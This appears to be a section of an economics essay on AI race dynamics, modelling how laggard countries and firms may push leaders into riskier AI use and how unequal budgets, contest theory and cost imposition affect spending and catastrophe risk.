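A country with this third motive wants the leader to win after using more AI than the leader had planned, and would be disappointed if it gave up. From outside, this looks like any other race, but a country that races to win hopes the leader will fall behind, and one that races to exhaust its rival hopes the leader will waste its money.

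### What a losing laggard wants

If the leader wins after a years of AI use, the laggard's expected utility is

e^(−σa) · (ū + ln c₂ + ln(1 − b) + ga).

By the usual stopping rule, the laggard wants the leader to stop when the bracket reaches g/σ, which happens at

a = 1/σ − (ū + ln c₂ + ln(1 − b))/g.

A laggard with a quarter of the leader's consumption would want 57.4 years. That is the 40 years the leader prefers, plus 13.9 because the laggard starts out poorer and 3.6 because defeat makes it poorer still. Even a laggard that started out as rich as the leader would want 43.6 years after losing, so starting out poorer strengthens the motive but isn't necessary for it.

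In a close race, the laggard has no reason to push the leader to use more AI. With a capability gap of 1.8 under the shared-frontier assumption, the leader already needs 154 years of AI use to deter the laggard, far more than the 57.4 the laggard wants. The laggard wants more than the deterring use only if the gap is above 3.5, or above about 26 under the own-growth assumption. These thresholds are the same for rich and poor laggards, because poverty raises the deterring use and the use the laggard wants by the same amount.

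Currie claims that a very poor laggard may race only to push the leader up, and connects this with the rare cases in which a poorer and less capable laggard makes the race more dangerous. To check the connection, let D be e^(−σΔ) and Q be −ln(1 − b)/(g(1 − D)). With the draft's sign error corrected, a wider gap that also means a poorer laggard raises the deterring use when

QD < (1 − D)/σ.

The loser wants more than the deterring use when

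QD < 1/σ.

Since 1 − D is less than 1, the first condition implies the second, so Currie is right that the loser wants more AI use in the rare cases where the first holds. But the second condition holds much more often. With Currie's link between consumption and capability, it holds once the gap reaches 3.5, where the laggard still has 70% of the leader's consumption. Widening the gap increases AI use in the race only once the gap is above 70.

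A more serious problem with the claim is that a laggard that wants the leader to use more AI can't necessarily make it do so. In Currie's model, the loser's AI use affects nobody once the winner has chosen. A laggard that intends to lose therefore gains nothing by racing unless it commits first and the leader sees the commitment. In Currie's second model, the laggard can't push the leader at all, because the leader moves first and a follower that accepts defeat spends nothing on AI.

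### Committing first

Suppose the laggard has a quarter of the leader's consumption and is 5 behind in capability, under the shared-frontier assumption. The leader would like to stop at 40 years, but a laggard this poor would then overtake and continue to 58.9 years, because its expected utility is 5.551 if it does so and 5.535 if it loses at 40 years. The leader therefore has to continue to 41.4 years to deter it.

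If the laggard moves first and commits to 62.4 years of AI use, the leader can match it with 57.4 years, because the leader wins ties. This is exactly the amount the laggard wants it to use. The survival probability falls from 66% to 56%, and the laggard's expected utility rises from 5.55 to 5.63. The laggard imposes ten percentage points of extra extinction risk on everyone, including itself, to raise its own expected utility by 1.4%. With γ = 2, the laggard's commitment raises AI use from 17.3 to 21.9 years, and its expected utility again rises by 1.4%.

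If the leader doesn't respond, the laggard has to carry out its commitment and win the race, even though it wanted to lose. The table shows the laggard's potential gain and loss in expected utility, assuming log utility, and how confident it must be that the leader will match.

| Case (c₂ = 0.25) | Leader's AI use without and with the push | Gain if the leader matches | Loss if it doesn't | Confidence needed |
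|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared frontier, gap of 5 | 41.4 and 57.4 years | 1.4% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Shared frontier, gap of 10 | 40.0 and 57.4 years | 1.7% | 4.7% | 73% |
| Shared frontier, gap of 13.9 | 40.0 and 57.4 years | 1.7% | 8.3% | 83% |
| Own growth, gap of 30 | 53.4 and 57.4 years | 0.1% | 1.0% | 92% |

At a gap of 5, the laggard would be almost as happy to win as to lose, so its threat is easy to believe. At wider gaps, winning requires so much extra risk that the laggard would regret carrying out the threat. In the last case, the push adds only four years.

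This use of commitment is unusual. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) studied rivals who spend effort to win a prize. He found that when one side can commit in advance, a favourite commits to more effort than it would otherwise make, and an underdog to less. A rival's effort only does harm there, so an underdog may gain by holding back and letting the favourite relax. The laggard in our example benefits from the leader's AI use, so it commits to using more AI itself to make the leader use more.

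The two sides also disagree about who should move first. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) discusses earlier work which found that in ordinary contests the underdog prefers to move first and the favourite prefers to move second. In the example with a gap of 5, however, both want to move first. The leader's expected utility is 6.70 if it commits before the laggard and 6.61 if it has to respond. If the leader could irrevocably stop at 41.4 years, the push would be pointless. But a leader can usually resume AI development after a pause, which makes it vulnerable to a threat.

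### Would the leader notice and believe the threat?

Morgan and Várdy study contests in which players can observe effort but not its effectiveness. They show that commitment can lose all its value if the other side has to pay even a tiny amount to observe it. The second player can work out what the first player will do, and so won't pay to look. The first player then has no reason to do anything except what would be best if unobserved.

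Commitment keeps its value if the second player can observe results instead of effort and the cost of observing them is low enough. Because results depend partly on luck, the second player can't deduce them and has a reason to look. A laggard may therefore influence the leader more by demonstrating a powerful AI system than by announcing a large budget.

The result doesn't carry over exactly to Currie's model, where a losing bid costs nothing. An unobserved laggard would have no reason to lower its bid, and the leader might keep responding to it. Real AI programmes are expensive, though, so a laggard that meant to lose would save the money if it thought nobody was checking.

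If both countries choose at the same time, the laggard's bid can't influence the leader, but the leader still responds to what it expects the laggard to do. The laggard's best plan for winning is to use AI for 58.9 years. If the leader expects this, it will use AI for 53.9 years, and the laggard will then prefer to lose. In this equilibrium, which is one of several, the laggard benefits from the leader's expectation and would do just as well using no AI.

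As in any race under Currie's rules, the leader prefers matching to losing. Against a bid of 62.4 years, it gets 6.61 by matching and 6.10 by letting the laggard win. If it must choose once and for all, it should match if it thinks there is at least a 15% chance that the laggard will carry on to 62.4.

A leader that can pause and resume does better to wait at 41.4 years unless the laggard gets close. The laggard then has to develop dangerous AI itself to make the leader respond, and Currie's model leaves out the risk this creates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind, gives the follower's AI its own hazard. If we add such a hazard of 1% a year to our example, the laggard loses its entire gain from the push after using AI for 1.4 years. It's hard to see how the laggard could make a convincing threat with so little AI use.

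### Does the leader's growth reach the laggard?

The laggard also has to benefit from the leader's AI. In the formula for what the loser wants, each year of AI use by the leader raises the laggard's consumption by the full 10%. If only a share s of the growth reaches the laggard, the use it wants falls to

1/σ − (ū + ln c₂ + ln(1 − b))/(sg).

When s is 80%, the laggard wants the leader to use AI for 46.8 years instead of 57.4. Below 71%, it wants less than the 40 years the leader would choose, so it has no reason to push for more. Below 43%, it would prefer that the leader not use AI at all. An equally rich loser wants the leader to go past 40 years only if s is above 94%.

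The history of earlier technologies isn't encouraging. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay on how poor countries would fare if AI greatly accelerated growth, starts with Mali, whose GDP per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is now about a twenty-fifth. If Mali had received 71% of Britain's growth, British income would have had to grow about 250-fold for Mali to fall that much further behind, far more than it did. The comparison is rough, because Mali did not depend only on British technology, but it suggests that the model's assumption is very generous to the poorest countries.

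The essay predicts something similar for AI. In its central scenario, rich economies automate all their work over 15 years, and poor countries follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The ten-year delay is an estimate based on research covering 25 technologies in 139 countries, which found that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones. New technologies now reach poor countries faster than they used to, but the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use them has widened.

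Low wages are one reason for the delay. In the essay's illustration, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but it costs $48,000 more than a worker in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. If the cost of machines relative to labour is ten times as high in a poor country as in a rich one, and machine costs halve every three years, automation becomes worthwhile in the poor country about ten years later.

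A delay in receiving the leader's growth matters less to the laggard than a permanent loss, but it can still remove the laggard's motive to race. Suppose the laggard receives all of the leader's growth ten years late and stays at its initial consumption until then. If its government discounts future welfare by 1% a year, it wants the leader to use AI for 53 years. At 2% it wants 48 years, and above about 3.4% it wants less than 40. So only a patient government might still race to make the leader use more AI.

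AI could shorten the delay by supplying expertise that poor countries lack, such as that of the chemical engineers needed to run a plant. Coefficient Giving takes this possibility seriously but doubts that it would outweigh the cost of machines and the shortage of infrastructure. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, was more pessimistic. He argued that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies, and that AI may automate the low-wage export industries through which a few poor countries caught up.

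These difficulties apply mainly to very poor countries, which are also the least able to threaten the leader. The essay counts China as a frontier economy because it is already automating its factories quickly. A country that can use AI this well doesn't have to wait long for the leader's growth, but it can also produce much of that growth itself. It would then have to explain to its people why it wanted the leader to take the next step.

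One reason a follower might race to make the leader use more AI is that following is easier than leading. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it can no longer learn from the leader after overtaking it. The follower therefore has a reason to want the leader to go faster while it stays second itself. Racing for this purpose makes the most sense for a country that is close enough to be a threat but still gets much of its progress from the leader.

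### Does the push help or harm?

By head count, the best amount of AI use is 46.9 years, or 48.7 if we include the consumption that the loser forfeits. In the main example, the push raises AI use from 41.4 years, which is below both figures, to 57.4, which is above both. A small push would therefore help overall, but the laggard has no reason to stop at the best amount.

The two errors almost cancel out. With forfeited consumption included, average expected utility is 6.127 before the push, 6.122 after it, and 6.144 at the optimum. If the laggard had four times the leader's population, the push would raise the average from 5.78 to 5.83. With γ = 2 and equal populations, the push can only do harm, because the leader's 17.3 years already exceed the head-count optimum of 13.7.

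### Has anyone done this?

The closest documented case is a 2008 auction of radio frequencies in the United States. Google wanted the winner of one group of licences, the C Block, to let customers use any device and application on its network. The Federal Communications Commission would impose these conditions only if bidding reached $4.6 billion. Whitt and Faber (2008), in *Cone of silence (finally) lifts on the spectrum auction*, explain that Google's top priority was to get the bidding to that level. In ten rounds, Google raised its own bid even though nobody was bidding against it.

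Google also made sure that winning would be an acceptable outcome. Whitt and Faber, who were lawyers for the company, say it was prepared to pay somewhat more than $4.6 billion for the licences. Verizon then outbid it, and Google got the conditions without paying for a licence. *The 'Google Effect' in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction* (Brusco, Lopomo and Marx, 2008), an economic study of the bidding, gives the same account of how the auction ended.

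Google had an advantage that a laggard in AI lacks. Once its bid reached $4.6 billion, the conditions applied no matter who won, so the bid had an effect even though it lost. Google didn't have to make Verizon go further than Verizon wanted. A mistake would have cost Google money but wouldn't have added to a danger everyone shared.

People who benefit from a rival's high bid don't reliably push it up. Haruvy and Popkowski Leszczyc (2015), in *The Loser's Bliss in Auctions with Price Externality*, ran auctions with 570 students in which every bidder, including the losers, received a share of the winning price. In theory, a larger share should raise bids. In sealed-bid auctions with three bidders, raising the share from zero to three-quarters barely changed average revenue, from 93 to 91. With six bidders, average revenue rose from 102 to 152. The authors conclude that bidders gave too little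 weight to the benefits of winning and too much to the benefits of losing.

Some of this caution may be sensible. *How (Not) to Raise Money* shows that when only the winner of a charity auction pays, bids stay low even in theory, because anyone who tops a rival's bid gives up the benefit of having the rival pay. A laggard in AI faces the same problem when it threatens to overtake, because if the leader lets it win, it has to take the extra risk itself. With only two or three serious competitors, the three-bidder auctions are more relevant, although students playing for small sums can tell us little about governments.

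No documented AI policy clearly has this motive. That is only weak evidence that no government has considered it, since a laggard that admitted it wanted to lose would make its threat less believable. But a laggard that wanted to win, or feared what a victorious leader might do, could behave in the same way. Currie himself describes a more plausible threat, in which China demands that the United States spend more on safety in exchange for not racing. A laggard that feared the leader's AI would use its influence to make the leader more careful.

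## Unequal budgets: who spends more

In the race described so far, the only downside for a country of using more AI has been risk. Real AI also requires chips, electricity and skilled people, so a competitor has to decide how much of its resources to put into the race. "Racing harder" can then mean spending a larger amount or a larger share of one's resources. If a leader with resources of 100 spends 40 on the race and a laggard with 50 spends 30, the leader spends the larger amount and the laggard the larger share. The amount affects who wins and how fast the technology advances, while the share measures how much a competitor gives up to compete.

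### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. He explained that a side that starts out poor has reason to invest relatively more in the struggle.

In his model, each side divides its resources R between production and struggle. The output of both sides goes into a common pot, and the struggle decides how they split it. If the sides put F₁ and F₂ into the struggle, side 1 receives the share

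F₁^m/(F₁^m + F₂^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive the struggle is. If one side puts in twice as much effort as the other, it gets twice as much of the pot when m = 1 and four times as much when m = 2.

Take the simplest case, in which m is 1 and each unit of resources produces one unit of output. Side 1 then receives

(F₁/(F₁ + F₂)) · (R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂).

Moving one more unit into the struggle increases side 1's share of the pot but makes the pot smaller. The two effects balance when

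F₂(R₁ + R₂ − F₁ − F₂) = F₁(F₁ + F₂).

Side 2's condition is the same with F₁ and F₂ swapped. Both conditions hold only if the two sides put in the same amount, each a quarter of their combined resources.

With resources of 100 and 50, each side spends 37.5 on the struggle, which is 37.5% of the richer side's resources and 75% of the poorer side's. Together they produce 75 and split it equally, so each has an income of 37.5. In peace, each side would keep its own output, and their incomes would be 100 and 50.

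Wealth limits what a side can spend, but it doesn't lead the rich side to spend more, because its extra resources are no safer from the struggle than the poor side's. A unit diverted from production shrinks the common pot by one and gives the side that diverts it the same increase in share, whether that side is rich or poor.

That limit matters once the poor side has less than a third of its rival's resources. If the rich side has 100 and the poor side has 20, the poor side puts all 20 into the struggle and the rich side puts in 29. The rich side then has an income of 42 and the poor side has 29, which is still more than the 20 it started with, because it takes a share of what the rich side produces.

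The common pot is an extreme assumption, because a country that loses an AI race would presumably keep most of what its people make. Suppose only 30% of each side's output goes into the pot and each keeps the rest. Both sides still spend the same amount, but now only 11.25, which is 11% of the rich side's means and 22.5% of the poor side's. Their incomes are 81 and 46, so the poor side gains only a little relative to the rich one and is worse off than in peace.

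In general, the two sides spend equal amounts as long as the poor side's resources are at least m/(m + 2) of the rich side's. The required fraction rises with decisiveness, m, from a third when m is 1 to a half when m is 2 and two-thirds when m is 4. Below that fraction, the poor side spends everything it has, and the rich side spends more. Hirshleifer found that the rich side increases its relative advantage only when the struggle is decisive enough. With resources of 100 and 50, this requires an m above about 4.3. At m = 5, the rich side starts with twice the poor side's resources and ends up with 2.4 times its income.

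A side can also be weak because it is less productive. Suppose both sides have resources of 100, but each unit side 1 puts into production yields twice as much as a unit from side 2. Side 1 then gives up more output for each unit it puts into the struggle, so it spends less, 44 against side 2's 62. As a result, the more productive side receives only 41% of the pot. *Economics of Conflict*, a handbook survey, lists this inverse relation between productivity and reward as one of the main subjects of conflict research. The relation suggests that an AI competitor with few other profitable uses for its engineers and chips may put more of them into the race.

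### A contest for a fixed prize

In many races, a competitor keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, which Fudenberg and Koh adapt for their leading example, describes such a race. Competitors vie for a fixed prize, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

Let the prize be worth 100 to both sides. The strong side pays 1 for each unit of effort, and the weak side pays 2, perhaps because its chips are worse. If their efforts are x₁ and x₂, the strong side keeps adding effort until the next unit is worth no more than it costs:

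100x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² = 1.

For the weak side, the condition is

100x₁/(x₁ + x₂)² = 2.

Dividing the second by the first gives x₁ = 2x₂. The strong side therefore makes an effort of 22.2 and the weak side 11.1, and the weak side wins a third of the time.

For effort, this is the opposite of Hirshleifer's result. But the weak side's 11.1 units cost 2 each, so each side spends 22.2. If the weak side also has only half the strong side's means, it again spends twice as large a share of them as the strong side does. With equal costs, each side would have spent 25. Both spend less here, the weak side because its money buys less effort and the strong side because it can stay ahead while spending less.

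The outcome changes if the sides value the prize differently. An AI system that raises output by a tenth is worth twice as much to an economy twice as large. The table shows what happens when the weaker side has half the budget, pays twice as much per unit of effort or values the prize half as much. The stronger side has a budget of 100, pays 1 per unit of effort and values the prize at 100.

| Disadvantage of the weaker side | Amounts spent (strong, weak) | Shares of means (strong, weak) | Weaker side's chance |
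|---|---|---|---|
| Half the means | 25.0, 25.0 | 25%, 50% | 50% |
| Twice the unit cost | 22.2, 22.2 | 22%, 22% | 33% |
| Half the means, twice the unit cost | 22.2, 22.2 | 22%, 44% | 33% |
| Half the means, half as much to gain | 22.2, 11.1 | 22%, 22% | 33% |

The weaker side does not spend the larger amount in any of these cases. It spends a larger share of its budget only when the budget is smaller but the prize is the same. For firms, profits from a world market may be such a prize. The last row is a better fit for countries that want AI mainly to grow their own economies, and in that case a small country has no reason to spend a larger share than a large one.

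Poverty can even reduce spending. Suppose two countries with equal populations compete for something that isn't money, such as security, and value it equally, but people in the laggard consume a quarter as much as people in the leader. Under log utility, taking a dollar from each person reduces utility four times as much in the laggard. The laggard then spends a quarter of what the leader spends, so both spend the same share of their consumption. With γ = 2, the laggard spends a sixteenth of what the leader spends. A poor country may therefore be more willing than a rich one to risk lives for growth, but less willing to pay for a lead in security. A large population can offset this by spreading the cost over more people.

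In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, players compete for a prize through an unsafe activity that endangers the survival of all of them if it exceeds an unknown threshold. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and whether a level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. A competitor with little to gain would therefore match one with much to gain, whereas in Tullock's contest it would put in less effort.

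Conflict theory therefore gives no general answer to whether the weaker side races harder. *Production Conflict Models*, which compares two models of fighting between groups, likewise finds that effort and welfare depend on a model's assumptions, and warns that the choice of model may shape the answer. The useful things to know about an AI race are how much of each side's output is at stake, how much each has to gain, and what each pays for progress.

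### When the laggard is discouraged

The weaker side can fall further behind during a race. Laggards can become discouraged when firms can see and respond to each other's progress, an effect that Fudenberg and Koh credit Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), among others, with studying. A laggard has less to gain from its next step than a leader that is about to finish, because it must catch up before it can win.

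Two equally rich firms compete over three rounds for a prize of 100, which goes to the first to win two. Each round is a Tullock contest with equal costs, so a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending in that round. If the firms have won one round each, both spend 25 on the last round and expect to gain 25 after costs. After the first round, then, the laggard is competing for a position worth 25, while the leader stands to lose 75 if the laggard draws level. The leader therefore spends more, 14.1 against the laggard's 4.7. The laggard has a one in four chance of winning the second round and a one in eight chance of winning the race.

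The two firms have the same budget throughout, but one lost round makes one spend a third as much as the other. In a race with several stages, a gap in capability can therefore affect spending more than a gap in wealth.

Discouragement is weaker if the laggard can leap ahead. Suppose winning the second round gives the laggard a 20% chance of a breakthrough that wins the whole race at once. The laggard then spends 8.9 on that round instead of 4.7, and the leader spends 17.8 instead of 14.1. An AI laggard that believes such a breakthrough is possible will be harder to discourage, even if it is wrong.

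The outcome also depends on how decisive the contest is. In the single contest with costs of 1 and 2, suppose the side with the higher effort always wins. Each side then has to be unpredictable, because its rival could beat any known effort by a small margin. In equilibrium, the strong side picks an effort at random between 0 and 50. The weak side stays out half the time and otherwise picks from the same range at random, so it wins a quarter of the time instead of a third.

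In such a contest between equals, each side spends 50 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize. With unequal costs, their total spending is 50, half as much. When the chance of winning is proportional to effort, inequality reduces total spending only from 50 to 44. Inequality therefore reduces spending more in a more decisive contest, but rivals spend more in that contest whether or not their costs are equal.

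In the three-round race, a firm that falls behind may stop making any effort if effort is decisive enough. If the higher effort always wins a round, two firms that are level before the last round will spend everything they could hope to gain. Drawing level is then worth nothing, so a firm that loses the first round gives up.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which states trade safety for performance, and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. This is compatible with discouragement, because a decisive contest may make a distant laggard give up, but it also gives close rivals more reason to sacrifice safety for a small lead.

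### Speed against safety

AI developers also have to divide their spending between speed and safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while spending on safety makes doom less likely but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed, and doom becomes more likely once AGI arrives.

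When the number of firms exceeds the model's critical number, each firm expects AGI to leave it worse off but races anyway. Dziuda, a co-author, explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Giving each firm more resources makes doom less likely when the number of firms is below the critical number and more likely when it is above.

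A small model with the same ingredients illustrates why the effect of resources might change direction, though its equations may not match the paper's. Each firm has resources R and puts a share y of them into speed. It reaches AGI at a rate of Ry a year, and if it gets there first, the chance of doom is y. The first firm to reach AGI gains 100 if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses 100 if doom occurs. Firms discount the future by 5% a year.

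The prospect of winning is worth 100 − 200y to a firm. By speeding up a little, it brings that prospect closer but gives up u, the value to it of the race as it stands. It also makes its own AGI more dangerous, at a cost of 200y. The firm is therefore content with its choice when

100 − 200y − u = 200y, so y = (100 − u)/400.

A firm puts less than a quarter of its resources into speed if it expects to gain from the race, and more than a quarter if it expects to lose. When every firm has more resources, AGI arrives sooner, so firms discount its consequences less. This makes the race more valuable to firms that expect to gain, and they take more care to protect that value. The race becomes worse for firms that expect to lose, and because going slowly would now postpone the loss only briefly, they put a larger share into speed.

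The table compares firms with R = 0.1 and R = 0.4, where R is the rate at which a firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed. The waiting times are averages.

| Number of firms | Chance of doom, R = 0.1 | Chance of doom, R = 0.4 | Wait for AGI, R = 0.1 | Wait for AGI, R = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 15.5% | 48 years | 16 years |
| 2 | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22 years | 5.8 years |
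| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 5.9 years | 1.4 years |

The critical number here is three. With six firms and R = 0.1, each firm expects to lose 12 if they all race, whereas none would lose anything if they all stayed out. A firm that dropped out alone would expect to lose 21, because it would still face the risk of doom created by the others but have no chance of winning.

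In the same example, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises the risk. With total resources of 0.6, the chance of doom is 21.9% with two firms and 28.1% with six. Polborn's own earlier model of an unsafe activity has the opposite result: the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Whether more competitors add to the risk therefore depends on how the competition works.

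Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues state these results in terms of the number of firms and the resources of each, and leave open what happens when one firm has more than another. In the small model, if one firm has resources of 0.4 and the other 0.1, the richer firm puts 18% of its resources into speed and the poorer one 25%. The richer firm still spends 2.9 times as much on speed, and it gets to AGI first about three-quarters of the time.

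The poorer firm neglects safety because it expects almost nothing from the race, while the richer firm is more careful because it expects a gain of 27 and has more to lose. The overall chance of doom is 20.0%, compared with 22.1% if the two firms split the same total budget equally. Inequality reduces the risk in this example because the more careful firm usually wins.

Raising the poorer firm's resources to 0.4 makes it more careful, but the overall chance of doom rises from 20.0% to 21.6% because the richer firm now faces a serious rival and puts more into speed. So the finding that extra resources improve safety when there are few firms does not always hold if only the poorer firm gets them.

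*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) places the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues among games in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. Firms in these games can't become discouraged when a rival pulls ahead or spend more after a breakthrough.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models competing laboratories during a period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to use for making AI more capable, while safety effort stays fixed. If the industry's total hazard at a given share doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, each laboratory chooses a larger share when there are more of them. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed hazard, the shares can fall as more laboratories join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

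Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, however, rivals only partly match one laboratory's restraint, and that restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all laboratories.

### What spending figures can show

Figures on AI spending could in principle show who races harder. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports from one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. In Gan's reference scenario, this share is 55%, with 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

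The 73% is a high share of computing costs, not of revenue, and it does not measure racing because it includes safety research and internal use as well as the development of stronger models. Anthropic, whose filing Gan also cites, describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves between research, model development, customers and internal use. A laboratory that spends heavily on new models may want to beat a rival, but it may also expect better models to earn more from its customers, which would be a reason to invest even for a monopolist.

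Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then calculates how strongly they must care about winning to choose that share. The assumed spending therefore determines the estimated strength of the motive. In the baseline, impatience and the risk that laboratories impose on each other explain less than a tenth of the incentive needed, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. If the period of rapid progress is shorter than about 13 months, no desire to win, however strong, can explain a 50% share.

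Comparing leaders with laggards would have the same problem. Suppose a leading firm spends 30% of its revenue on AI (30 out of 100) and a trailing firm spends 60% (12 out of 20). We would expect this if both were competing for the same prize with different means. But training a good model may require spending at least 12 whatever a firm's size, or the trailing firm may pay twice as much for each unit of computing power. It may also be a young firm spending money from investors who expect revenue to come later, in which case revenue is a poor measure of its means.

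Spending as a share of output is also hard to interpret when comparing the United States and China. Private firms do much of the spending, and they may be competing with other firms in their own country. The two countries may pay different prices for the same chips, and their wages and other prices differ too. If China spent a smaller share than the United States, it might be less interested in the race, discouraged by a capability gap, or unable to buy the chips it wanted. If it spent a larger share, it might be racing harder or just paying more for the same progress.

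Even perfect spending figures could be interpreted differently under different models. In the version of Hirshleifer's model in which only part of each country's output is at stake, two equal countries each spend half of that part. If each spent 2% of its output on AI, they would be acting as if 4% of output were at stake. But they could spend the same amount if they had no conflict and expected AI to repay the investment.

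Changes in spending over time would be more informative than a single comparison. If a laggard cut its spending when a rival pulled ahead, even though its own costs and prospects had not changed, that would be evidence of discouragement. If it spent more whenever the gap narrowed, it would be responding to the contest. Researchers would still have to rule out a common cause, since a breakthrough that changes the gap often also changes what everyone expects to earn from AI.

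## Racing to drain a rival's resources

A competitor may push a rival into extra effort that it expects to be wasted, whereas a laggard that pushes the leader to use more AI hopes to share in the growth. Overspending on one programme leaves the rival less money for others and may weaken it later. Defence planners call this strategy cost imposition. *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman, 2014) defines it as choosing weapons, deployments and methods so that an adversary suffers more hardship in peacetime than one does oneself.

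### Two origins

In economics, the idea comes from the study of monopolies. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a dominant firm to harm smaller competitors. In predatory pricing, the firm sells at a loss until they leave the market and hopes to recover the money afterwards. If it raises their costs instead, they cut output, prices rise, and it can profit immediately. This second strategy is more credible because the competitors don't have to leave and the dominant firm doesn't need larger financial reserves than theirs.

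Raising competitors' costs can be unprofitable if it also raises the dominant firm's own costs. Suppose an advertising campaign adds $2 to the dominant firm's average cost per unit and $6 to its competitors' marginal cost, because they have to advertise more to keep up. If the market price rises by half of the competitors' increase, or $3, the dominant firm gains $1 per unit. If customers are more sensitive to price and the market price rises by only $1.50, the firm loses 50 cents per unit.

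Salop and Scheffman also mention research races as a way to raise rivals' costs. As in the advertising case, the less efficient firms have to match what the efficient one does. If a unit of effort costs the efficient firm 1 and its rival 2, matching each unit the efficient firm adds costs the rival twice as much. But a rival that can give up instead of matching won't necessarily spend more.

The military version goes back to Andrew Marshall, who wrote *Long Term Competition with the Soviets* for the American research organisation RAND. According to its summary, available in German as *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), the United States could probably force the Soviet Union to spend more in some areas, which would keep that money from going to things that threatened the United States more. The summary also warns that the United States' own rising costs might price it out of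 the competition.

Andre (1990) writes in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* that Marshall's interest in organisational behaviour and in Harvard Business School's work on strategy strongly influenced the report. The aim was to achieve American goals at less cost than the Soviets achieved theirs. This aim is broader than draining the Soviet Union, because a country can also become more efficient without making its rival spend anything.

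A country can't reliably drain a rival that hardly reacts to what it does. Marshall was sceptical of the common belief at the time that American and Soviet forces developed in close response to each other. The RAND summary calls such theories either demonstrably false or highly questionable, and says that the more serious secret studies found slower and more complicated interactions.

### Who can make whom spend more

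In Tullock's contest, the reaction depends on strength. In the earlier example, with a prize of 100 and unit costs of 1 and 2, each side spends 22.2, which buys the strong side 22.2 units of effort and the weak side 11.1.

Suppose one side can commit to an effort first and the other sees it. If the weak side commits to x₂, the strong side does best with an effort of

x₁ = 10√x₂ − x₂.

This rises with x₂ until x₂ reaches 25, where it peaks at 25, and then falls. If the strong side commits to x₁ instead, the weak side's best reply is

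x₂ = √(50x₁) − x₁.

This peaks when x₁ is 12.5 and falls to zero when x₁ is 50. At the equilibrium, the strong side therefore increases its effort when the weak side does, because the weak side is becoming a serious rival. If the strong side tries harder, the weak side cuts back because its chances are getting worse. Near equilibrium, only the weak side can force its rival to spend more by trying harder.

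The weak side drains little from its rival relative to what it spends. If it doubles its effort to 22.2, it spends an extra 22.2, while the strong side's spending rises only from 22.2 to 24.9. However much the weak side spends, the strong side won't spend more than 25. The table shows this case and others. "Net gain" is a side's expected share of the prize minus its spending.

| Commitment | Strong side spends | Weak side spends | Strong side's net gain | Weak side's net gain |
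|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, both choose at once | 22.2 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Weak side doubles its effort | 24.9 | 44.4 | 27.9 | 2.7 |
| Strong side doubles its effort | 44.4 | 5.4 | 49.8 | 0.3 |
| Strong side eases off to 12.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 25.0 |

The weak side's extra effort also improves its chances of winning. After counting the prize, doubling its effort leaves it 8.4 worse off and leads the strong side to spend 2.7 more. The weak side thus gives up about 3 for each additional unit its rival spends.

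If the weak side raises its effort only slightly to make its stronger rival spend more, it loses less than it would with a large increase, but still as much as the extra amount the rival spends. At the equilibrium, the weak side's own extra effort costs it almost nothing on balance, because a better chance of winning offsets the expense. Its loss comes from the rival's response. The rival spends until one more unit of money brings it one more unit of expected prize, which the weak side loses. Forcing the rival to spend more is therefore worthwhile only if the weak side values a unit spent by its rival at more than a unit of its own.

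The weak side would push hard only if it valued the rival's loss very highly. If it values each unit the rival spends at 2 units of its own, it commits to an effort of 14.1, and the strong side spends only 1.2 more than in the equilibrium. The weak side would double its effort only if it valued each unit the rival spends at about 15 of its own.

A rich side often has more reason to drain its rival, because a given loss hurts a poor rival more. But in this contest, the weak side spends less when the strong side tries harder. The strong side can make it spend more only by easing off, so that the race looks winnable. Cutting its effort to 12.5 leaves the strong side 6.9 worse off and makes the weak side spend 2.8 more.

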